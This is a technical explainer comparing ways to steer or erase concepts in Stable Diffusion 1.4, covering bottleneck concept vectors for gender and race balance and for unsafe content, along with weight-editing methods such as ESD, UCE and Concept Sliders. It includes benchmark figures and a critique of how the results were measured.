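Suppose each of the 1,000 training pictures takes 50 sampling steps. Guidance needs two runs of the U-Net per step, so making the pictures takes roughly 100,000 runs. Fitting the vector with one picture per training step, as in the pseudocode, takes another 10,000 runs, plus the gradient calculations. Making the pictures would therefore take most of the computation, and using 200 instead of 1,000 would cut that part by 80%. Learning a new concept this way takes modest computation compared with training an image model, but much more than writing a prompt.

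The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 860 million parameters (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*), about 10,500 times as many numbers as the finished vector. At four bytes per number, the vector takes up about a third of a megabyte and the U-Net about 3.4 gigabytes. A user could keep vectors for hundreds of concepts with one copy of the model and choose between them for each picture.

However, a concept vector is specific to the network it was learned on. A vector for "female" works only because of how the up-sampling blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 process it, and new weights can change its effect. In one comparison, Li and colleagues used ESD, a method that fine-tunes the model to stop it producing a chosen concept, in this case nudity. They learned new safety vectors for the fine-tuned model because its weights differ from the original's. They don't report how well the old vectors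 would have worked on it, so it is unclear how much a model can change before its vectors need replacing.

Even with the same weights, the vector fits only the 8×8 grid of a 512×512 picture. For a 768×512 picture, the middle of the U-Net has a 12×8 grid, so the user would have to stretch the vector or learn a new one. Podell and colleagues removed the lowest level of the U-Net in SDXL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion. SDXL's middle block works on a 32×32 grid for a 1024×1024 picture, so a vector from version 1.4 doesn't fit it either.

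## Adding and removing concepts during generation

Once training has produced a concept vector c, using it takes one extra addition at every denoising step:

h ← h + λc

A positive scale λ strengthens the concept, and a negative one suppresses it. Li and colleagues added the vectors unscaled (λ = 1) in their main experiments.

The rule leaves one practical detail open. Classifier-free guidance runs the U-Net twice per step, with and without the prompt, and multiplies the difference between the two noise estimates by 7.5. Let δ be the change that the vector makes to a noise estimate, and suppose it is about the same in both runs. Adding the vector in both runs changes the guided estimate by

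δ + 7.5·(δ − δ) = δ

Adding the concept vector only in the run with the prompt changes the guided estimate by 7.5·δ. The paper's formulas don't distinguish this from adding it in both runs, so λ = 1 could mean two very different strengths. Anyone repeating the experiments should first check which was used.

### Balancing gender and race across professions

Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws almost every doctor as a man if the prompt doesn't mention gender. To even this out, Li and colleagues pick one vector at random for each image, with equal probability. For gender they choose between "male" and "female", and for race between "Black", "white" and "Asian".

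They tested this on the 36 professions of WinoBias, a benchmark built around gender stereotypes. None of these professions had appeared in the vectors' training prompts. Each profession had five prompts, such as "a portrait of a doctor" and "a headshot of a doctor", and the paper reports 150 images per profession. CLIP then labelled each image "male" or "female", depending on which word's text vector was closer to the image's vector.

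The deviation ratio turns the labels into one number per profession:

Δ = max_c |N_c/N − 1/C| / (1 − 1/C)

C is the number of groups, N is the number of images, and N_c is the number that CLIP assigned to group c. The numerator is the largest gap between any group's share and an equal share. The denominator scales the result so that 1 means all images are in the same group. If CLIP labels 144 of 150 doctors as men, their share is 0.96 and Δ = (0.96 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.92, which is the value for plain Stable Diffusion. With three groups, Δ is at least 0.5 whenever one group is missing.

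Averaged over the professions, the gender Δ fell from 0.68 to 0.17 and the race Δ from 0.56 to 0.23. If every profession were at the average, the gender split would have changed from 84–16 to roughly 58–42. A race Δ of 0.23 corresponds to one group having about 49% or 18% of the images instead of a third. Farmers remained the worst case for race, with a Δ of 0.50.

The images also matched their prompts about as well with the vectors as without them. The CLIP score, which measures the similarity between an image and its prompt, was 27.51 without vectors, 27.33 with the gender vectors and 27.19 with the race vectors.

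A harder version of the test added the word "successful" to every prompt, which often makes Stable Diffusion draw men. The vectors reduced the average gender Δ from 0.70 to 0.23 and the average race Δ from 0.48 to 0.20. But adding "successful" sometimes undid most of their effect. With the vectors, the gender Δ was 0.08 for carpenters but 0.66 for successful carpenters.

### Where the vectors failed

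The vectors worked almost perfectly for most professions but badly for a few. Seven professions account for more than two-thirds of the remaining gender imbalance: construction worker (0.80), hairdresser (0.72), housekeeper (0.66), receptionist (0.64), nurse (0.62), developer (0.40) and secretary (0.36). The other 29 average about 0.06.

These values allow a rough estimate of how often a vector worked, assuming that the sampler used the two vectors equally often and that the "male" vector always succeeded for construction workers. Δ has no sign, but the majority of construction workers was presumably still male, so a Δ of 0.80 means that 90% of the images show men and 10% show women. The "female" vector was active in half of the images, so it succeeded in about one in five of those. In general, if the stronger vector always succeeds, the weaker one has a success rate of 1 − Δ. This gives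 28% for hairdressers and 38% for nurses, where the "male" vector was presumably the weaker one. Li and colleagues don't report these rates directly, so they are calculated here from the published table.

The assumption of equal use is probably correct, with each vector applied to a fixed half of the images. Nine of the 36 professions have a Δ of exactly 0.00, whereas independent random draws would produce an exact tie in only two or three. The gender values are all multiples of 0.02, which fits 100 images per profession better than 150, since no split of 150 images rounds to 0.02.

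A strong initial bias doesn't explain the failures by itself, because farmers, labourers, mechanics and sheriffs also started at a Δ of 1.00 but ended between 0.08 and 0.16. However, Δ cannot exceed 1, so Stable Diffusion could associate construction work with men more strongly than it does law enforcement, and both would still start at 1.00.

The training method seems to be responsible for some of the failures. Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *RespoDiff*, also add a constant shift to the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they train it differently. They start generating "a person", stop at a random timestep, and train the shift so that the network's noise estimate for "a person" matches its estimate for "a woman" on the same noisy picture. A second constant, which they add to the first, keeps the result close to what the network would have estimated without any shift. Their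 gender Δ averages 0.14, only slightly better than 0.17, but the results for single professions differ a lot:

| Profession | Plain Stable Diffusion | Vectors of Li and colleagues | Vectors of Sreelatha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Sheriff | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Secretary | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Nurse | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
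| Receptionist | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Housekeeper | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Hairdresser | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A constant shift can therefore produce male nurses and housekeepers quite reliably. One plausible reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues train the "male" vector only on noised pictures of men. During generation, the vector has to work on a half-formed picture that may already be becoming a picture of a woman, a case training never included. Sreelatha and colleagues train on pictures from the generation process itself, but this didn't help with construction workers or developers.

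Raising λ might help with the difficult professions, but it could also cause new errors. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) added fixed gender vectors to the outputs of cross-attention layers and found that no single scale suited every prompt. A small scale was too weak against a strong bias, and a large one could override a gender named in the prompt, as in "a photo of a male nurse". Sometimes the old and new signals mixed, and the person's gender became ambiguous. The same problem should arise in h-space because the rule h ← h + λc doesn't take the prompt into account, so the user has to decide which prompts should get a vector.

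### How reliable the CLIP labels are

CLIP recognises gender well when a face is clear. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that it correctly labelled 95.54% of 11,299 photographs of real faces. When they cropped the photographs to the area around the eyes, CLIP was strongly biased towards "male". A hard hat or a small, distant face might have a similar effect, in which case some of the apparent failures for construction workers would be labelling errors. Labelling errors are probably not the main explanation, since UCE, a method that edits the diffusion model's weights, has a Δ of 0.06 for the same profession.

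Another problem is that some generated images don't show one person with a visible face. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, labelled 6,000 images from three newer models by hand. The annotators couldn't determine a gender in 12.48% of them, for example because they showed several people, nobody, or someone from behind. CLIP assigns a gender to these images anyway. Its overall bias score was about seven times further from the human result than that of FairFace, a classifier made for faces, although CLIP did better on the clear images.

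Errors of this size could not produce the whole improvement in gender balance. Suppose one image in eight was unclear, and CLIP labelled all of these in the way that most favoured the vectors. If it labelled the clear images correctly, their true average Δ would still have fallen from at least 0.63 to at most 0.34. The results for single professions are much less certain than the average. CLIP also had to choose from two genders and three races, so the scores don't cover anyone outside these categories.

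### Subtracting a concept or learning its opposite

One way to remove a concept is to learn a vector for it and subtract that vector during generation. To remove the concept "sexual", Li and colleagues generated pictures of "a sexual person", learned a vector from those pictures paired with the prompt "a person", and multiplied the vector by −1 during generation.

The alternative is to learn the opposite concept directly. They generated pictures from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, then trained a vector on those pictures using "a gorgeous person" alone as the prompt. They call this vector "anti-sexual" and add it with λ = 1. With a negative prompt, they don't have to name an opposite such as "dressed", which would cover only some of what makes a picture non-sexual.

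They compared both methods on 931 prompts that tend to produce sexual images. Automatic classifiers flagged these shares of the images as inappropriate:

| Method | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 0.375 |
| Subtracting "sexual" | 0.298 |
| Adding "anti-sexual" | 0.217 |

Adding a learned "anti-sexual" vector removed about twice as much sexual content as subtracting the "sexual" vector. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because training the "anti-sexual" vector optimises directly for harmless images, while subtraction extrapolates in a direction not covered in training.

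This explanation is reasonable. For a small enough shift, the effect on the noise estimate is nearly linear:

ε_θ(h ± λc) ≈ ε_θ(h) ± λ·J_t·c

where J_t is again the Jacobian. If this held exactly, subtracting a vector would do precisely the reverse of adding it. For longer vectors the approximation gets worse, and the training loss only ever checks the network at h + c, so nothing keeps its behaviour sensible at h − c. Subtraction can still work, as it did with Kwon and colleagues' smile shift.

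The two vectors also come from different prompts, which may have contributed to the gap. The "sexual" vector encodes the change from an ordinary person to a sexual picture, while the "anti-sexual" vector encodes the change from a suggestive prompt to a harmless picture, which is much closer to the change needed for the test prompts. A fairer comparison would use the same base prompt for both vectors and try several scales, since −1 may not be the best scale for subtraction.

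Both methods apply the same shift to every image, whether or not the concept is present. The "anti-sexual" shift is as large for a picture of a mountain as for a picture of a nude. The mountain picture has no sexual content to remove, so the shift at best does nothing and otherwise moves the image away from the prompt.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is more selective. At each step, the method computes one noise estimate for the user's prompt and another for a text listing unwanted content, such as violence, nudity and drug use. It then compares the two estimates number by number and corrects mainly the numbers where the difference falls below a threshold. It can also wait several steps before intervening, so that the overall composition forms first. The method runs the U-Net three times at every step, once more than guidance alone.

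### Results on prompts that lead to inappropriate images

The 931 prompts are part of I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a benchmark that Schramowski and colleagues built from real users' prompts. They searched Lexica, a site that collects Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 keywords in seven categories and kept the prompts for each keyword's top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Only 1.5% of these contain toxic language, so a filter for bad words would miss nearly all of them.

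For the full benchmark, Li and colleagues added the sum of two vectors, "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence". They generated five images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it: NudeNet, which detects nudity, or Q16, which covers a broader range of offensive content. They also combined the vectors with the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD):

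| Category | Plain Stable Diffusion | Vectors | SLD | SLD and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Hate | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Self-harm | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Sexual | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Shocking | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Violence | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| All prompts | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

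The safety vectors reduced the overall share from 0.41 to 0.27. SLD alone did better, reducing it to 0.20, and SLD combined with the vectors reduced it to 0.16. The vectors also lowered the share in a model fine-tuned with ESD.

The vectors also reduced harassment, a concept neither of them represents. Its share fell by nearly half, more than the shares for sexual content (about 42%) and violence (about 32%). Perhaps many of the harassment images were also flagged for violence. Or the vectors may make images calmer and more ordinary in general, which would lower every category but would be a less precise effect than the names "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence" suggest.

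Simpler methods also work well. Schramowski and colleagues put their list of unwanted content into an ordinary negative prompt, which needs no training and no vector, and the flagged share was 0.18. With the strong setting of SLD and no vectors, the share was 0.13, lower than for the medium setting with vectors. They generated ten images per prompt instead of five, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but their result for plain Stable Diffusion was similar (0.39). Adding vectors therefore does improve on the medium setting of SLD, though a stronger setting might have worked as well without them.

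A better-trained shift might also close much of this gap. Sreelatha and colleagues report 0.16 for the same two concepts with constant bottleneck shifts and no SLD. In the same comparison, they report 0.27 for plain Stable Diffusion, while Li and colleagues report 0.41. The 0.27 is probably a mistake, because Sreelatha and colleagues' own figures for the seven categories range from 0.34 to 0.51.

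The classifiers limit how much any of these numbers can show. Q16 flags many harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the false positive rate is about equal to the share flagged under their maximum setting, which was 0.09. If 9% of harmless images are flagged in every condition, the true share p follows from the flagged share F:

p = (F − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09)

This gives about 0.35 for plain Stable Diffusion and 0.20 with the vectors, a reduction of 44% instead of 34%. The correction is rough because the false positive rate may well differ between conditions.

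Q16 also learned what counts as inappropriate from people in the United States, who rated images from immoral to moral, so its classifications may not match the judgments of people elsewhere. Results based on NudeNet depend on which body parts researchers count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, counted 612 exposed body parts in images from plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P prompts, but 326 were feet, bellies or armpits.

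Li and colleagues' results date from 2023–24 and apply to Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the same model, the newer method of Wu and colleagues reduced the count from 612 to 13. This method adjusts the shift according to how strongly the unwanted concept is present.

### The cost in image quality

Li and colleagues ranked their vectors for the seven I2P categories by how well each worked alone, then added them up one at a time:

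c_M = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_M

Each additional vector made the images less inappropriate, but also less realistic and less faithful to their prompts. Li and colleagues noticed that a long combined vector tends to push the image away from the prompt. The losses were especially large for categories such as "hate", perhaps because they are abstract and cover many different kinds of pictures. Li and colleagues kept the top two vectors as a compromise.

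Some growth in length is unavoidable when the vectors are added. The sum of seven vectors of equal length is √7, or about 2.6, times as long as one of them if they are at right angles to each other, and 7 times as long if they all point the same way. The safety vectors probably fall between these two cases, since they all lead away from disturbing content. Multiplying the sum by a smaller λ would shorten it but also weaken each concept.

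To measure the cost of the two-vector version, they generated images from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. One of the two measures was FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares generated images with real photographs as groups. An image classifier turns every picture into a list of features. With μ_r and Σ_r for the mean and covariance of the features of the real photographs, and μ_g and Σ_g for those of the generated images,

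FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and it is 0 when the means and covariances are identical. With the safety vectors, FID rose from 14.09 to 15.98. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell from 31.33 to 31.03.

Li and colleagues describe this as roughly the same quality, which seems fair. COCO captions are a suitable test of a constant shift, because most of them describe scenes with nothing to remove. But both scores are averages over thousands of images, so a few badly damaged pictures would hardly change them. They also don't measure how much each image differs from the one the same noise and caption would have produced without the vector. FID also varies between experiments. Li and colleagues measured 19.35 for SLD, while Schramowski and colleagues had reported 16.90 for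 the same setting, a larger difference than the one the vectors caused.

Gender and race vectors may damage image quality more. Sreelatha and colleagues report that the gender vectors of Li and colleagues raise FID on COCO to 23.59 and the race vectors to 17.47, compared with 14.91 and 12.82 for their own vectors. They write that they took the older method's results from the tables in Li and colleagues' paper, but those tables don't contain these scores, so it is unclear who measured them. In their example pictures, the older vectors also give some analysts and cashiers unrealistic clothes or unclear surroundings, and the women often look sad or elderly. The "female" vector may also encode a mood or an age, which would be consistent with the leakage that Li and colleagues saw in vectors trained on real photographs.

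### Prompts that ask for "no violence"

Safety vectors can also help with prompts that already ask for harmless content. A prompt for a tense chase scene with "no violence" may bring violence into the picture by mentioning it. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, write 200 prompts of this kind. Some asked for no violence or no sexual content, and others for people of "either" gender or of "diverse" races. For each prompt they added the matching vector and compared the result with plain Stable Diffusion, using 3,500 images in total:

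| Request in the prompt | Measure | Plain Stable Diffusion | With vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender balance | Δ | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Racial balance | Δ | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| No sexual content | Share flagged by NudeNet | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| No violence | Share flagged by Q16 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The vectors helped most with sexual content and violence, but the classifiers still flagged about a quarter of the images in the first category and about a third in the second. The vectors could add little racial diversity because the prompts already specified it and Stable Diffusion's images were largely diverse without them.

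Li and colleagues chose the matching vector for each prompt themselves. A working system would first have to recognise the request in the text, and its mistakes would add to the failures. They also didn't compare the vectors with the simplest remedy, deleting "no violence" from the prompt and entering "violence" as a negative prompt. They trained the "anti-violence" vector on pictures made this way, so the negative prompt might work at least as well without training a vector.

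## How this differs from fine-tuning cross-attention layers

Another way to change what a diffusion model draws is to edit its weights. Most methods of this kind work on the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. Each layer has a matrix W_k that turns the vector p for a piece of the prompt into a key, and a matrix W_v that turns it into a value:

k = W_k·p and v = W_v·p

A word's key helps determine which positions in the image draw on it, and its value is what those positions receive. If an edit makes W_v return the value of "painting" when given the vector for "Van Gogh", the name no longer adds his style to the image.

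Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices hold about 19 million weights. That is roughly 2% of the U-Net, but more than 200 times as many numbers as a concept vector has. The same matrices process every word of every prompt, so an edit meant for one word can affect others. (It is also possible to steer the outputs of these layers without changing any weights, as a later method called CASteer does.)

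The best-known editing methods, ESD, Ablating Concepts and UCE, date from 2023. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses all three as baselines.

### ESD: training the model away from a name

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) needs only the name of the unwanted concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start with two copies of the model and train one of them. At each training step, that copy partly generates a picture from the name y, for example "Van Gogh". The frozen copy then estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. Training moves the first copy's estimate for "Van Gogh" towards

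ε_frozen(x_t, t, ∅) − η·(ε_frozen(x_t, t, y) − ε_frozen(x_t, t, ∅))

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with g = −η. When prompted with the name, the trained model therefore moves away from what the original model would have generated, and ordinary guidance then amplifies this reversal.

ESD has two variants. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u tunes everything in the U-Net except those layers. Later descriptions often get this wrong. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as tuning all parameters.

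ESD-x suits concepts that a prompt has to name, such as an artist's style. Thirteen people looked at real works by an artist and then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Pictures from plain Stable Diffusion averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12. Using the artist's name as a negative prompt lowered the rating only to 2.22. Pictures in the styles of artists that ESD-x had not erased still averaged 2.92, so it damaged other styles slightly.

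Nudity is harder for ESD-x to remove because it often appears in images even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the sexual prompts of I2P, classifiers flagged 23% of the images from ESD-x and 12% of those from ESD-u, both with η = 3. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that removing nudity requires changes outside the cross-attention layers. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes this and suggests that the negative-guidance objective may be the real problem.

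Stronger erasure also does more damage to unrelated images. With ESD-u, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the drop in a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. Changing η requires retraining.

### Ablating Concepts: giving a name a new meaning

ESD specifies what the model should avoid, but not what it should draw instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), the user chooses a replacement, called an anchor. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, the anchor is "cat".

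*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests two training objectives. One, which is close to the method of Li and colleagues, pairs generated pictures of ordinary cats with captions that say "Grumpy Cat" and trains on these pairs with the usual noise-prediction loss. In both methods, the prompt doesn't match the picture, and training compensates for the mismatch. Li and colleagues train only a vector at the bottleneck, whereas here the model's weights change, so that "Grumpy Cat" comes to mean an ordinary cat.

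The other objective compares the model's two noise estimates for the same noisy picture x_t:

‖ε_θ(x_t, t, "a photo of a cat") − ε_θ(x_t, t, "a photo of a Grumpy Cat")‖

Only the second estimate changes in response to this loss, so "Grumpy Cat" moves towards "cat". This objective converged faster, with results at least as good. It probably helps that the target is the model's own estimate, which contains less randomness than the noise in a single training example.

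Kumari and colleagues also compared editing three parts of the model: the key and value matrices, the text embedding, and all the weights of the U-Net. Editing only the embedding worked well for a concept's exact name but often failed when the name was slightly misspelled. Editing the key and value matrices worked much better with misspellings but did slightly more damage to similar concepts. Tuning all the weights worked best for preventing exact copies of training images, reducing the share of close copies from 60.1% to 0.3% across eight such images.

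### UCE: solving for the new matrix

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training steps at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, list the words to edit and the words to preserve, and then calculate the matrix that best satisfies both lists. Let p_i be the vector of a word to edit and v_i* the output they want for it, and let p_j be the vector of a word to preserve. The new matrix W minimises

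Σ_i ‖W·p_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖W·p_j − W_old·p_j‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

W = (Σ_i v_i*·p_iᵀ + Σ_j W_old·p_j·p_jᵀ) · (Σ_i p_i·p_iᵀ + Σ_j p_j·p_jᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation is the same for W_k and W_v, and editing all the layers takes less than a minute. v_i* is the old output for "art" when erasing an artist's style, and the old output for an empty prompt when toning down nudity.

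A two-dimensional example shows what happens to words on neither list. Suppose W_old is the identity matrix, so every word's output equals its input. The edit should send the word (1, 0) to (0, 1) and preserve the word (0, 1). The second bracket is then the identity matrix, and the solution is

W = [0 0; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both requests come out exactly right. But a third word, (0.6, 0.8), now maps to (0, 1.4). It has lost its first component entirely and gained the same amount in its second, although nobody asked for any change to it.

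The obvious remedy is to add the third word to the list of words to preserve. The solution becomes

W = [0.18 0.24; 0.82 0.76]

and the third word now maps to (0.3, 1.1), which undoes half of the damage. In return, the edited word ends up at (0.18, 0.82) instead of (0, 1), and the word (0, 1) moves to (0.24, 0.76). A 2×2 matrix can't satisfy three conflicting requests, so the errors are spread over all of them.

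Real word vectors have 768 numbers, which leaves much more room, but the lists can be long too. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, pictures for everyday captions were about as good as before. With 500 erased, FID rose from 14.49 to 72.40. (UCE also asks for every coordinate direction to be preserved, which ensures that the inverse exists and discourages large changes.)

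UCE can be very precise for concepts that a prompt names directly. When it erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%. Accuracy on the other nine objects was 79.8%, slightly higher than before. With ESD-u, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, and accuracy on the others fell to 63.2%.

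To balance gender for each profession, the program generates test pictures, labels them with CLIP, and adjusts how much of "male" and "female" goes into the target output. It repeats this until the split is within five percentage points of even, then moves the profession to the preserved list.

The stopping rule corresponds to a deviation ratio Δ of at most 0.10, but only 10 of the 36 professions met that threshold in the final test. Clerks, counselors and writers ended up less balanced than in plain Stable Diffusion. Later edits probably disturbed earlier ones despite the preserved list, although the loop could also have stopped too early because it used only a small number of test pictures.

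### Concept Sliders: weight changes with a dial

A weight change can be adjustable too. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, keep the original weights W_0 and add a scaled correction to them:

W = W_0 + s·B·A

The user sets s during generation, much like the scale λ of a concept vector. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has low rank and the two matrices take little storage. At rank 4, the correction to a 1280×768 matrix needs 8,192 numbers instead of 983,040.

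To train an age slider, for example, they move the estimate for "person" towards

ε_frozen("person") + η·(ε_frozen("old person") − ε_frozen("young person"))

On its own, this objective can also change race or gender. Repeating the comparison with race named in both prompts, as in "old Asian person" and "young Asian person", and adding up the differences cut the share of edited pictures in which race or gender changed from 36% to 10%. The low rank also helps, since the figure was 19% with full matrices. A similar correction might reduce leakage in concept vectors, for instance by training on prompts that all name an age or a race.

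Sliders and concept vectors are closely related mathematically. In the simplest case, B is a single column b and A a single row aᵀ. For an input x, the correction then adds

s·(a·x)·b

to the layer's output. This is a fixed direction b, as with a concept vector, but the amount depends on how well the input matches a. A slider can therefore act strongly on some inputs and hardly at all on others, which a constant vector cannot do.

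Sliders need not involve cross-attention. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes them as corrections to attention layers, while *CASL* (2026) trains them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without the cross-attention layers. The performance of sliders is therefore not evidence for or against editing cross-attention layers.

### What the choice of method changes in practice

| | Concept vector | ESD | Ablating Concepts | UCE | Concept Sliders |
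|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations at the bottleneck | Cross-attention weights (-x) or all other U-Net weights (-u) | Usually the key and value matrices | Key and value matrices | Small matrices added to the weights |
| Role of wording | Same shift for every prompt | Large for -x, smaller for -u | Large | Large | Depends on the layers |
| Changing the strength | Set λ | Train again | Train again | Calculate again | Set s |
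| Undoing it | Leave out the vector | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights | Set s to 0 |
| Work per concept | 1,000 pictures and 10,000 training steps | 1,000 training steps | About five minutes | Under a minute, plus test pictures for balancing | About 1,000 training steps |
| Part of the released weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after merging |

Some of these differences are less fundamental than they look. Anyone who keeps a copy of the old weights can undo any edit, or weaken it by taking a weighted average of the old and new weights. Gandikota and colleagues found that raising a slider's scale had the same effect as retraining it with a larger η. A concept vector could also be stored in the model file as a constant that the network always adds after the middle block.

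The number of training steps is also a poor guide to how much compute a method uses. Each ESD training step first generates part of a picture, which takes about 25 denoising steps on average if a full picture takes 50. At two U-Net runs per denoising step, 1,000 training steps take roughly 50,000 runs. Training a concept vector takes about twice as many runs with 1,000 training pictures, but fewer than ESD with 200.

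Whether a change is part of the weights matters most to developers who publish their models, and much less to companies that run the model on their own servers. If the weights are released, a vector in a separate file protects only people who use it. The ESD paper claims that users cannot circumvent its edits even if they have the weights. But Kumari and colleagues say that their method doesn't stop someone with full access to the weights from putting a concept back, and it seems safer to assume this of all these methods.

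### Does a cross-attention edit depend on the wording?

An edit to the key and value matrices acts through the vectors of the words in the prompt, so it should weaken when the wording changes, but it isn't tied to one exact phrase. In an experiment with ESD-x, Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", in separate runs. They then generated 100 pictures from prompts that used the tower's actual name, which was never part of the fine-tuning. The tower appeared in 79 pictures from the original model and in 38 on average after the edits.

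The tests of Li and colleagues with and without "successful" in the prompt show the effect of wording more directly, because they included UCE as well. The average deviation ratios were:

| Test | UCE | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" | 0.35 | 0.20 |

On the ordinary prompts, the two methods are about equally good, with UCE slightly ahead on race. Adding "successful" to the prompts makes UCE much worse but barely affects the concept vectors on average. With UCE, all the pictures of successful bakers, carpenters and counselors showed the same gender, according to CLIP. In 11 of the 36 professions, UCE was less balanced than plain Stable Diffusion on the same prompts.

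Li and colleagues explain that UCE has to correct each biased word separately, and "successful" was not among the words it corrected. The text encoder adds to the problem because it processes text from left to right. The vector for "doctor" is therefore different after "successful", so the edited matrix receives an input that the edit was not calculated for.

The two methods also differ in how they produce an even gender split. UCE has to set the odds for each profession close to 50–50, so any extra word that favours one gender can shift the odds. The vector method picks "male" or "female" at random for each picture, outside the network, so the vector only has to be strong enough to overcome the prompt. Some of its robustness may therefore come from this random choice rather than from h-space. A pair of gender sliders with the same random choice would be a good test of this, but Li and colleagues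 didn't run one.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The UCE paper had already named "successful" as a problem, reporting that 88 of 100 pictures of "a successful person" showed men, so Li and colleagues tested UCE only on a known weak point. They also took the 0.22 from the UCE paper but apparently reran its code for the other three averages, so part of the increase from 0.22 to 0.52 may come from differences between the two runs. The race results don't have this problem, because the UCE paper contains no race scores, and they show a smaller increase.

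The overall averages also don't show that the vectors work very well for most professions but fail badly on seven, while UCE's errors are spread more evenly. On those seven, the vectors' average gender Δ is 0.60, compared with 0.29 for UCE. On the other 29, the vectors average 0.06, compared with about 0.21 for UCE.

### Adding vectors to a fine-tuned model

Li and colleagues also added their safety vectors to a model that ESD had already fine-tuned against nudity, and the share of inappropriate images on I2P fell from 0.32 to 0.27. The appendix gives the checkpoint as "ESD-nudity-u-1", which is ESD-u, the variant that tunes all of the U-Net except the cross-attention layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding vectors to a model with tuned cross-attention layers would reduce inappropriate images further, or which of the two methods works better.

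Plain Stable Diffusion with vectors also scored 0.27, so fine-tuning first brought no overall gain. The combination did better than vectors alone on sexual content, with a share of 0.13 against 0.22, but worse on harassment, at 0.26 against 0.18. ESD had targeted only nudity, so the lack of progress in other categories is unsurprising. It is less clear why the vectors became less effective against harassment. They were trained anew on ESD's weights and may have turned out less well.

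The two methods had similar side effects on images generated from everyday captions. Li and colleagues measured an FID of 15.36 for ESD and 15.98 for their vectors. Images made with the vectors matched the captions slightly better, with a CLIP score of 31.03 against 30.05 for ESD.

### Why removing a concept harms its neighbours

The spillover in the two-dimensional example may be impossible to avoid completely. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that reliably erasing a concept must damage others that share its activations. They treat the activations from many prompts about one concept, such as "horse", as a region. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of this region that also belongs to other concepts. They estimate κ at 0.81 for "horse", which overlaps heavily with "foal" and "donkey", and at 0.27 for "castle".

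Their argument assumes that the chance of seeing a horse can't change faster than some rate L as the activations move. To bring that chance from near 1 down to ε, an edit must therefore move the activations by at least (1−ε)/L. Part of the region belongs to other concepts, so their activations move too. If γ is the average movement for other concepts, then

γ ≥ κ·(1−ε)/L

With the same L and ε, the minimum disturbance is three times as large for horses as for castles, though the actual disturbance can be well above the minimum. The proof needs a further assumption, because the volume of an overlap doesn't by itself determine how many prompts for other concepts fall inside it.

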